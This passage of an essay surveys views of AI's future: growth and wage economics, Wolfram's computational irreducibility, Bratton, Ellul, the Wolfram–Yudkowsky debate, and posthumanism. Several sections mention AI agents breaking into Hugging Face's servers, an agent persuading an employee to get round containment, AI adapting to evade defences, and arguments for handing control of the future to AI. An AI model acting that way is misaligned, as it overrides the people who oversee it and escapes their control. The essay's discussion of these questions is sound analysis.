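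Extra machines can't sustain growth for long in an economy that relies on human workers. A second excavator is not much use without a second driver, and the supply of drivers depends on how many children people had twenty years ago. If AI can drive excavators, the economy can manufacture drivers too, and use part of their output to make more.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines how much AI automation could speed up economic growth. It defines growth as explosive if world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous record. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, while one growing at 3% takes about 23.

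Their main argument is about ideas. A formula for a new drug can serve a billion patients as easily as one, so an economy with twice as many researchers, workers and machines should produce more than twice as much. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, including AI workers, and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K grows and ideas stay the same. Ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and American data suggest that 10% more research effort eventually raises A by only about 3.2%. Growth still accelerates if β plus 0.32 is greater than 1. That requires β to be above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines would have to raise output by at least 60% with no new ideas at all. This is a fairly undemanding condition, provided that machines really can do everything.

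A second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If software could use it as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers. But in the same model, if investors divide their money to maximise growth, each AI worker has only about $6,400 of other equipment, compared with about $424,000 per worker in the United States today, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. An AI accountant might manage with $6,400 of equipment, but an AI farmer or surgeon could not. The model produces this result because it assumes that extra labour can make up for missing equipment fairly easily.

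They also consider a simple burst, in which AI takes over many tasks within a few years and output jumps to a higher level but doesn't keep growing explosively. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century, but warn against confidence in that estimate. The objections they take most seriously include regulation and shortages of things that are hard to produce quickly, such as energy and land.

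### What a bottleneck does

Erdil and Besiroglu also summarise the best-known opposing model, by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It builds on William Baumol's observation that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day. As factory goods become cheaper, work of this kind takes a growing share of spending, and progress in factories contributes less to overall growth. An economy could therefore automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary pace.

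How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for programming. Suppose substitution is somewhat easier, with an elasticity of one half, and that an economy divides its workers and machines evenly between two equally important groups of tasks. Then

Output = (½X⁻¹ + ½Z⁻¹)⁻¹

where X and Z are the amounts of each kind of task the economy completes, both starting at 1. Now AI makes the first group free, so that X is unlimited and its term vanishes. If everyone stays where they are, Z is still 1 and output is 2. If the workers and machines that used to do the first group move to the second, Z doubles and output is 4. Making 90% of tasks free, and not just half, would raise output tenfold without the move and a hundredfold with it.

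If half of all work became free, the economy would only quadruple. That is growth of about 7% a year over 20 years, or less than 3% a year over 50. Moving workers into the remaining work is also the slow part, as it was with factory electricity, because an accountant can't become a nurse overnight. At an elasticity of 0.25, output would rise by only about 150%, even after workers had moved.

Amodei makes much the same point in words. Just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, extra intelligence helps little when something else is the limiting factor. Cells divide at their own speed, for example, and particle physicists lack data. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with laboratory ones. In the formula's terms, this would turn tasks of the second kind into tasks of the first.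 The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how many tasks will remain of the second kind, and for how long.

### What happens to wages

Bottlenecks limit growth but benefit the people whose work is the bottleneck. In the example above, some tasks are free, so all the income goes to whoever does the rest. If people do those remaining tasks, their pay quadruples too.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens as the bottleneck disappears. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, machines can do all tasks below a level of complexity that rises over time. The table shows a small version of the model, in which the elasticity is again one half and a machine does as much as a worker on any task both can do.

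| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 1 |

When machines can do half the tasks, employers need people for the other half, and wages more than double. When machines can do three quarters, only a few tasks still require people, and three machines per worker are too few to cover the rest comfortably. Some people end up doing the same tasks as machines, and their wage equals the return on a machine. If the economy then builds more machines, people can go back to the tasks only they can do, and the wage rises to 4. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Full automation ends the race because no task requires a person any more. Between the last two rows, output rises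 by a quarter while the wage falls by three quarters.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) simulates how automation could affect growth and wages. If automation continues at its historical pace and never reaches every task, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it. If AI can do every task within 5 or 20 years, growth is up to ten times faster, but wages collapse. If AI automates many jobs quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and later recover.

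Andreessen's argument about wages is therefore incomplete. He is right that, in a competitive market, pay follows what an additional worker adds to output. But technology can raise the average output per worker while reducing what one more worker adds, as it does in the third and fifth rows. Andreessen also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. This implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Amodei thinks the principle will hold in the near future, when AI does 90% of a job and people become more valuable for the remaining 10%, but expects it to fail once AI is good and cheap enough at everything.

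People might also prefer other people for some work. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which society could reserve for humans. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after full automation became possible. Altman similarly says that people care about other people and not much about machines. This preference seems likely to protect some jobs, but no one knows whether it could support billions of workers.

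### The record so far

Investment in AI is growing extremely fast. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of a $10.3 trillion total from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications took. There are signs that an economy already near full employment is having trouble building everything at once. Memory chip prices have climbed, and construction other than data centres, power and housing has fallen by 13% in a year, with factory construction down 22%.

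Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the AI boom. He estimated that data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because about three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, which do not count towards American output. In the model, losing both the construction and the share gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point the next year, which would not cause a recession.

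These figures measure spending on AI. Abundance depends on what the country gets in return, which should appear as higher productivity. Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff economists, reached a similar view with data up to about June. It found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But a measure that adjusts for extra equipment and for heavier use of existing staff and machines grew by just 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

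Furman is still optimistic. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July Furman estimated that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI well and were seeing large gains. Furman's best guess was that annual productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over 20 years, growth of 1.5% would make workers 35% more productive, and 2.5% would make them 64% more productive. Growth of 10% would make them nearly seven times as productive, and only this resembles what Altman and Amodei describe.

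Early figures can be misleading, as they were with electricity. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, although a productivity boom based on information technology was already well under way. Current productivity data also mostly reflect weaker models than those now on sale.

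Labour market data are more suggestive. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. In the year to June, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI, and hardly changed elsewhere.

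The study acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing also suggests that AI did not cause all of it, since employment started falling when ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that the wider labour market was healthy in mid-2026, with unemployment at 4.3%. The difference by age and industry is harder to explain without AI, though it is small.

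Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that white-collar industries have kept producing more with fewer people. Abundance should begin this way, but it reaches customers only when competition lowers prices. If law firms do more work with fewer juniors and keep their fees the same, the gain goes to the partners.

### Who would own the machines

Andreessen's main evidence that gains spread widely is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The internet is a good example, and Smith cites research that finds large benefits to ordinary households from online shopping and fast connections. But Nordhaus studied the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, when nearly all adults who benefited from cheaper goods had wages or a pension to buy them with. His estimate also doesn't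 measure how the other 98% is divided between workers and the owners of capital.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wage approaches the value of the computing power that could replace them. That wage could still be high if the same computing power could otherwise be used for something valuable, such as discovering medicines. But wages stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output would grow about as fast if everybody stopped working, which explains the paper's title.

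Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and most people own very little. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of the country's wealth and receive between 10% and 20% of its income, depending on how one counts taxes and benefits. If wages disappeared and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, that half would receive about 2.5% of all income. Output would have to rise between fourfold and eightfold for them to be as well off as they are now. With a tenfold rise they would be better off on average, although families with no savings would still receive nothing.

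Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the gap would also keep widening. In the past, capital became less profitable as it accumulated, because each new machine needed workers, and their wages rose. This would not happen with machines that need no workers. If capital earns 20% a year, a family that has to spend nine tenths of its return sees its wealth grow by 2% a year, while one that spends a tenth sees it grow by 18%. After 20 years, the first family has about one and a half times its original wealth, and the second has 27 times. Trammell and Patel recommend steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries because owners would otherwise move it abroad.

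Their prediction depends on nearly complete automation, which is some way off, and on rich families continuing to save their money instead of spending it or giving it away. The logic otherwise seems sound. A society that rich could at least afford the remedy easily. If output rose tenfold, a tax of 10% of output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Altman is right in this sense that new policies would become affordable, but whether governments would adopt them depends on how much political power people keep after employers stop needing their labor.

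Supporters of abundance disagree about the form such help should take. Andreessen thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals". Amodei expects it to be a small part of the answer. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would prefer to use AI revenue to create jobs in care, education and public services. His plan suits an economy that still needs people in those jobs, but after full automation the wages would amount to a basic income that people had to work to receive.

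### What stays scarce

Robots could make a house very cheap but could not make more land near the centre of Paris. Suppose a lake has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. If every family's income triples, the price of a place on the lake rises until only 100 families are still willing to pay, and 900 go without, as before. If only some families' incomes triple, they outbid the others. An economy with cheap goods and unequal ownership of capital could therefore leave many people with excellent appliances but homes in less desirable locations than before.

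The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Some are limited by nature, like the lake. Others are valuable because other people don't have them, such as a place at the most admired university or a seat in the front row. AI tutors could give every child a better education, but only a tenth of children can rank in the top tenth. As other goods become cheaper, people will probably spend a growing share of their income competing for positional goods, much as Baumol's reasoning implies for string quartets.

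Scarcity of this kind can also affect necessities. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals to their model, its scarcity can eventually stop growth and make the fall in wages worse. Machines also need the land and energy that people use for food and heat. Food could become more expensive for a worker whose wage has stopped rising, because the owners of data centres can pay more for the same power. Competition for land is a distant worry, since farming uses far more of it than data centres do, but competition for electricity is a nearer one. Cheap solar or nuclear power would ease it, which is presumably why Altman and Andreessen mention energy together with intelligence.

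Medicine has the fewest of these problems. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth just as much to a patient after everyone else has had it, and once researchers have found a drug, factories can often make more of it cheaply. Amodei guesses that half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, and cites the eradication of smallpox as a precedent. He may be too optimistic about clinics and supply chains, but poor countries could get much of this benefit without American incomes or a share in an AI company.

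## AI as autonomous computation

Several thinkers hold that computation follows its own course and need not serve human purposes or resemble human thought, whereas supporters of abundance see AI as a source of things that people want. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues from very simple programs. The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton argues from the way instruments such as the telescope have changed what people believe about themselves. An older group of writers argued from how societies adopt machines.

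Wolfram's version is the most precise. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) argues that advanced AI will be hard to predict for the same reason that the weather is. The argument rests on Wolfram's finding in the early 1980s that tiny programs can produce very complicated behaviour that nobody put into them.

### Five rows of Rule 30

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and a rule for producing the next row. Each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours:

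| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, the first five rows are:

```
Row 1          1
Row 2        1 1 1
Row 3      1 1 0 0 1
Row 4    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Row 5  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of row 3, for instance, has 1, 1 and 1 above it, so it is 0. The middle cell of row 4 has 1, 0 and 0 above it, so it is 1.

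The left edge is easy to predict because the leftmost new cell always has 0, 0 and 1 above it, which makes it 1 in every row, including the billionth. The middle column, however, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and goes on to look random. When Wolfram offered prizes for answers about this column in 2019, nobody knew a way to find a distant cell that was much quicker than filling in the rows above it. That means filling in 25 cells for five rows, and a billion billion for a billion rows.

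Wolfram believes that the middle column is computationally irreducible, meaning that no such shortcut exists. He was relying on experiment rather than proof, since one of the 2019 prizes was for settling this question. He calls predictable features, such as the left edge, "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them.

### The argument from irreducibility

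Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including brains, storms and many small programs, can do equally sophisticated computations. A scientist therefore has no general computational advantage over the system they are trying to predict, and usually can't work out what it will do before it does it.

This principle is a hypothesis. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that another automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation given a suitable first row, but there is no comparable proof for storms. Equivalent systems can also run at very different speeds. Rule 110 would take an extremely long time to do what a laptop does in a second, so the principle doesn't imply that people could keep up with a superintelligence.

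Wolfram's case about AI has three steps:

1. AI that uses the full power of computation performs irreducible computations.
2. No rules or tests can therefore guarantee how it will behave.
3. As AI systems come to run more of the world, they will form a "civilization of AIs" that people live alongside, as they live alongside nature, predicting parts of it and adapting to the rest.

According to Wolfram, the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to keep AI from doing irreducible computation, which means giving up much of its power. He expects the AI world to have its own equivalents of hurricanes and ice ages, and advises people to build a civilisation for which such events "don't fundamentally matter". This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor advocate, although they would reject his reasoning. Wolfram's view has changed little since. In *Future of Science Technology QA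 LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026), he describes natural and computational systems as just doing what they do, and science as a bridge to the small part of their behaviour that people can understand.

### Where goals come from

Wolfram thinks computation has no purpose of its own. A program follows its rules, and any goal has to come from outside it. People have used Rule 30 to generate random numbers, but the program does not aim at randomness. People get their goals from biology and culture, and Wolfram expects AI that exists only on computers to get its goals from people.

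This leaves people with a permanent job. If irreducible processes always hold something more to discover, automation will never finish the work, and for this reason Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* firmly concludes that AI cannot solve science. No machine can explore every possible path either, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth taking. People would also have to choose the principles that AI follows. Wolfram thinks this choice has no correct answer, and suggests that different groups might adopt different "AI constitutions". He warns against letting any of them run unattended, because an AI that simply applies its constitution has no way to recognise a bad result as a mistake, whereas legislators can amend a law that turns out badly.

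Wolfram's claim about goals applies mostly to how AI starts. He also says that AI may pick up a "drive to win" from human behaviour, and that a civilisation of AIs would eventually have its own history and do things that people could no longer describe in terms of goals they recognise. Even now, a person can set an AI's goal without choosing how the AI pursues it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

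### How deep the computation goes

Wolfram raised the best objection to the first step. ChatGPT produced each word by passing data through its network once, with no loops, and such a computation is too shallow to be irreducible. Feeding the text back in allows deeper computation in principle, but Wolfram thought that ChatGPT hardly ever did any. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he still said that language models cannot run code "in their brains", although they can call on other software to run it.

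The objection is now much weaker, because agents spend hours writing and running their own programs, which can be as irreducible as any others. The first step is therefore plausible for the systems of late 2026, even if each pass through the network is still shallow.

The agent's conduct may still be predictable in the ways that matter. Suppose a program uses Rule 30 to shuffle a pack of cards by repeatedly swapping two of them. It may be impossible to predict the final order without running the program, but anyone can predict that there will still be 52 cards, because a swap never adds or removes one.

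### Proofs about one program

The second step, from "no complete prediction" to "no guarantee", is too quick. Wolfram accepts that people can be sure of particular features, but denies that they could prove an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. He cites the halting problem and Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

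Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. These theorems mean that any general checker must fail on some programs. They do not rule out checking a particular program, and engineers who want a guarantee can write a program so that it is easy to check. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years.

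Proofs of this kind are becoming easier to produce. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes how laborious it is to prove in Lean, a program that checks proofs, that a simple calculation runs quickly, even when this is too obvious for a textbook to mention. The post's main example of a theorem without a Lean proof was out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had already released one. Later that month, OpenAI published a new algorithm with a Lean proof of how long it takes on every possible input.

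A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has one for "does nothing bad". A developer might prove that the software around an agent never connects to an unapproved address, whatever the agent writes. But the agent could still persuade an employee to make the connection, and the guarantee could fail if the hardware did not behave as the developer assumed. Wolfram is right that a general guarantee of good conduct is out of reach at present, but the mathematics does not rule out every useful guarantee. A narrow one about containment could prevent a good deal of harm.

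### A shortcut that experts did not expect

The algorithm that OpenAI published in October refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3-SAT. This is the problem of determining whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Trying every combination for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a quadrillion for 50 variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that better algorithms could reduce this number, but that every algorithm would still need at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

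The evidence for this was mostly that people had tried hard and failed. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, wrote that more than 50 years of work had barely improved on brute force. Fortnow, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), thought researchers were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, but said nobody could be completely confident in them.

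As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

with an unknown constant in the exponent. The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.46 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Older algorithms already achieved about 0.39. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the discovery will never beat the methods people use in practice.

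The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about the hardest cases of a whole class of problems, while irreducibility is about whether a particular process has a shortcut, so refuting the hypothesis has no direct implications for Rule 30. But people believe in both largely because they have looked for shortcuts without success, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that failed attempts are not mathematical evidence. Proving that a problem is hard is very difficult. The most famous question of this type, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick solution (P versus NP), was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

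This is a reason to be less confident that any given AI system is irreducible. It is also a reason to be slightly more hopeful that researchers, perhaps with AI's help, will find some parts of its behavior they can predict, but only slightly, because the shortcut in this case is useless in practice.

### Is AI like the weather?

The third step's comparison with nature is apt in one respect, because people manage quite well with partial predictions. For example, a forecaster can tell a town to evacuate without tracing every molecule of air.

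But developers can retrain an AI, which no one can do with a hurricane. Wolfram replies that knowing an AI's underlying rules would not let people determine its final behaviour. This is true of a single attempt, but as MacAskill pointed out, developers can keep retraining a system for as long as they remain in control of it. AI could also be worse than the weather, because unlike a storm, it could learn what people predict it will do and change its behaviour to avoid their defences.

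Nature is also not especially safe. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the life that existed then, though the microbes had no goals. Wolfram acknowledges that nature could wipe people out, and that people have had billions of years to adapt to nature but not to AI.

Wolfram takes some comfort from irreducibility. For any achievement, some possible program would surpass the current best, so no AI can be the best at everything. Wolfram infers that there will be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner. This inference is weak, because a better program may exist in the abstract without anyone ever finding or running it, and a system can dominate existing ones without being the best possible. Humans are far from the best possible animal, yet gorillas depend on human decisions for their survival. Wolfram concedes that an ecosystem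 might take time to form, and that the present concentration of AI in a few systems is a danger.

### Bratton and the mirror

Bratton uses "planetary computation" to mean the worldwide mass of networks, sensors, data centres and models, which no one designed as a whole. In "After Alignment", a talk published by his research programme Antikythera, he argues that some technologies matter most for what they reveal. Telescopes helped show that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. People know about climate change through sensors and supercomputer simulations, so the idea itself depends on planetary computation. Bratton expects AI to bring a similar shock by showing that intelligence is not unique to humans.

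Bratton therefore opposes making AI mirror human culture. People complain both that AI reflects human prejudices too faithfully and that it departs too far from human values. He notes that these complaints seem to conflict, but allows that both can be true in different respects. A model might copy an employer's bias when sorting job applications and also break into a server that no employer would have accessed. He thinks that building AI to match people's picture of themselves would keep them from learning what it could teach them. For example, he says that research on how AI detects edges in images led scientists to a previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain. He wants alignment to run in both directions, with AI learning from culture and culture adjusting to what AI discovers.

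Mathematicians are already doing some of this. Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a proof that was simpler and easier to follow. How the idea applies to values is less clear. Climate models can establish that the planet is warming, but not how much a miner's livelihood should count against a tenth of a degree of warming. Bratton's aim, "viable planetary futures", is also a human value, and he offers little help in deciding which of AI's lessons should change a society and which it should resist.

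In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, Bratton argues that keeping AI companies under state control is not the same as controlling AI in the long term. Treaties could govern nuclear weapons because everyone understood their destructive effects, but nobody yet knows what AI's effects will be.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, Dale Carrico objected to an earlier Bratton essay, from 2015, arguing that describing software as an alien intelligence hides the people responsible for it. Carrico blames bankers, auditors and regulators for the 2008 financial crash, and regards their trading programs as instruments. A bulldozer whose driver has collapsed is dangerous, but calling it intelligent doesn't help anyone get out of its way. This is a good warning against using AI to excuse people, but it works less well for AI agents, because people trying to contain an agent have to anticipate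 what it will try next, which they never have to do with a bulldozer. Carrico also assumed that AI had repeatedly failed, which was more reasonable to believe in 2015.

### Technology out of control

The idea that technology runs itself is much older than these arguments. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" for the search for the most efficient method in every area of life. He argued that technique had become autonomous because a firm or state that rejects the measurably best method falls behind, and so has little real choice. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. For example, a school might start marking essays by machine and end up teaching the kind of essay the machine can mark.

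Bratton, who calls himself "something of a technological determinist", shares part of Ellul's diagnosis but not his gloom. Ellul argues that technology escapes control because people compete, so an agreement to stop competing might in principle restore control. Wolfram bases his position on the irreducibility of computational processes, which no agreement could change. He comes closest to Ellul when he predicts that people will hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper, or because the decisions come too fast for them.

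Ellul's claim is too strong as a general law. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody seems to have done it in secret. But the pressure Ellul described is much harder to resist with AI, because AI gives a company or an army a large advantage over its rivals, while cloning a person would give them little.

### Where Wolfram and Yudkowsky part

Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, debated these questions with Wolfram for more than four hours in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), an episode of the machine-learning podcast MLST. According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), the two only really engaged with each other's arguments in the fourth hour, after long digressions on consciousness, ethics and physics.

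Wolfram and Yudkowsky agree that people can't predict an advanced AI in detail. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent. You can predict that you will lose even though you can't foresee the opponent's moves, since you would play as well yourself if you could. The result of a process can thus be predictable even when its steps aren't, so computational irreducibility does little to answer the argument that AI will take over.

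Wolfram and Yudkowsky also came to more or less agree about unintended goals. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account on the forum LessWrong, Wolfram worked out how small quirks of training could leave an AI with at least one subgoal that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed about whether an arbitrary goal in a very capable system is usually lethal. Yudkowsky thinks it is, because of instrumental convergence. Wolfram compared possible goals to the possible shapes of mollusc shells. He argued that if every shape exists somewhere, each fits somewhere in its environment, and there is no particular reason to expect a strange one to destroy the rest.

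The comparison makes sense if each system has about as much power over the others as one mollusc has over another, which is likely if Wolfram is right to expect an ecosystem without a winner. Yudkowsky is talking about a system strong enough to reorganise the world around a single aim. Their dispute depends largely on how much power one system could gain and how single-mindedly it would use that power. The listener reports that, near the end, Wolfram urged Yudkowsky to firm up the rough calculations behind his argument because the two had different intuitions. One commenter on the post remembered Wolfram also saying in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced".

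## AI as a posthuman transition

Wolfram expects people to live alongside a civilisation of AIs. People who see AI as a posthuman transition think such a civilisation could replace humanity as the main shaper of the future, and some would welcome that. They disagree about whether the successors should be machines or altered humans, and about what those successors would owe existing people.

### What makes a being posthuman

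The philosopher David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) defines the posthuman by where a being can live rather than by its intelligence. Roden starts from the "Wide Human", a worldwide network of people and the things they live with, such as languages, cities, farm animals and computers. Something belongs to the network if it depends on the network to function and also contributes to it, so even a toothbrush is "widely human".

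A wide descendant is anything that results from a technical process started by part of the network or by an earlier wide descendant. It could be a genetically altered child or a computer program. A being is posthuman if technical change has taken it out of the network, or if it descends from such a being. Roden described these beings as going "feral" and later added that they would acquire purposes people had not set.

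In 2013 Roden wrote that AI did not qualify as posthuman, because people had to build, maintain and power it. That is still true, even of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, which ran on chips and electricity that people supplied. The self-copying robots Altman describes would come much closer to qualifying.

Roden also discusses two rival definitions. For Bostrom, a posthuman has at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. For the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, a posthuman must be radically enhanced in a way that prevents them from having children with ordinary people. Roden's definition and these two often differ on whether a given being counts as posthuman.

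| Case | Bostrom | Agar | Roden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk who is in perfect health at 170 | Posthuman | Human | Human |
| A radically enhanced group that can't have children with its neighbours but shares their cities | Posthuman | Posthuman | Human |
| An AI that rules the world but needs people to run its power stations | Posthuman | Does not apply | Not posthuman |
| Simple robots that mine, repair and copy themselves on the Moon | Probably not | Does not apply | Posthuman |

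By Roden's definition, an AI that takes control of the future isn't necessarily posthuman, and posthumans could exist without disturbing anyone. The definition also doesn't imply that posthumans would be better than people. He thinks they might be so different that nobody could judge their lives before meeting them.

### Enhancing people, replacing them, and questioning "the human"

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Bostrom's essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", in which he asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever and have invented new forms of art. In this story, the reader becomes posthuman instead of being replaced.

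Successionists accept or welcome AI taking humanity's place. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if people went extinct. Torres dislikes the term because it makes the danger look confined to a small group. Many people who reject replacement by AI still want transformed humans, perhaps uploaded to computers, to replace the biological species. For someone who would refuse to be uploaded, the two outcomes could be equally bad.

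Critical posthumanists, who mostly work in literature and cultural studies, ask who counted as "human". Writers such as Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti argue that Western humanism took a self-sufficient, rational and usually male European as its standard and ranked everyone else below him. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), published on the theorist Stefan Herbrechter's website, supports "decentring" the human but warns people not to argue away their own role during an ecological crisis. Most of these scholars offer successionists little support. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), N. Katherine Hayles called Moravec's idea of moving a mind into a computer a nightmare because it treats the body as disposable.

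People could also survive and let AI direct the future, which supporters call "handover". This would be succession without extinction, since AI would replace people as the main shaper of the future. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter argues for handing over to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, because such AIs would probably be more virtuous than people and make better decisions. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) gives one estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports some kind of handover. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the idea in November and wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

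### From mind children to a worthy successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. He argued that for most of history, genes carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next, but that culture now carries much of it and changes far faster. Once machines can maintain and extend culture by themselves, he argued, it will no longer need human bodies. Moravec regarded these machines as humanity's children, and elsewhere called them "ourselves in more potent form". He thought humans should be happy to be surpassed by them, as good parents are by their children.

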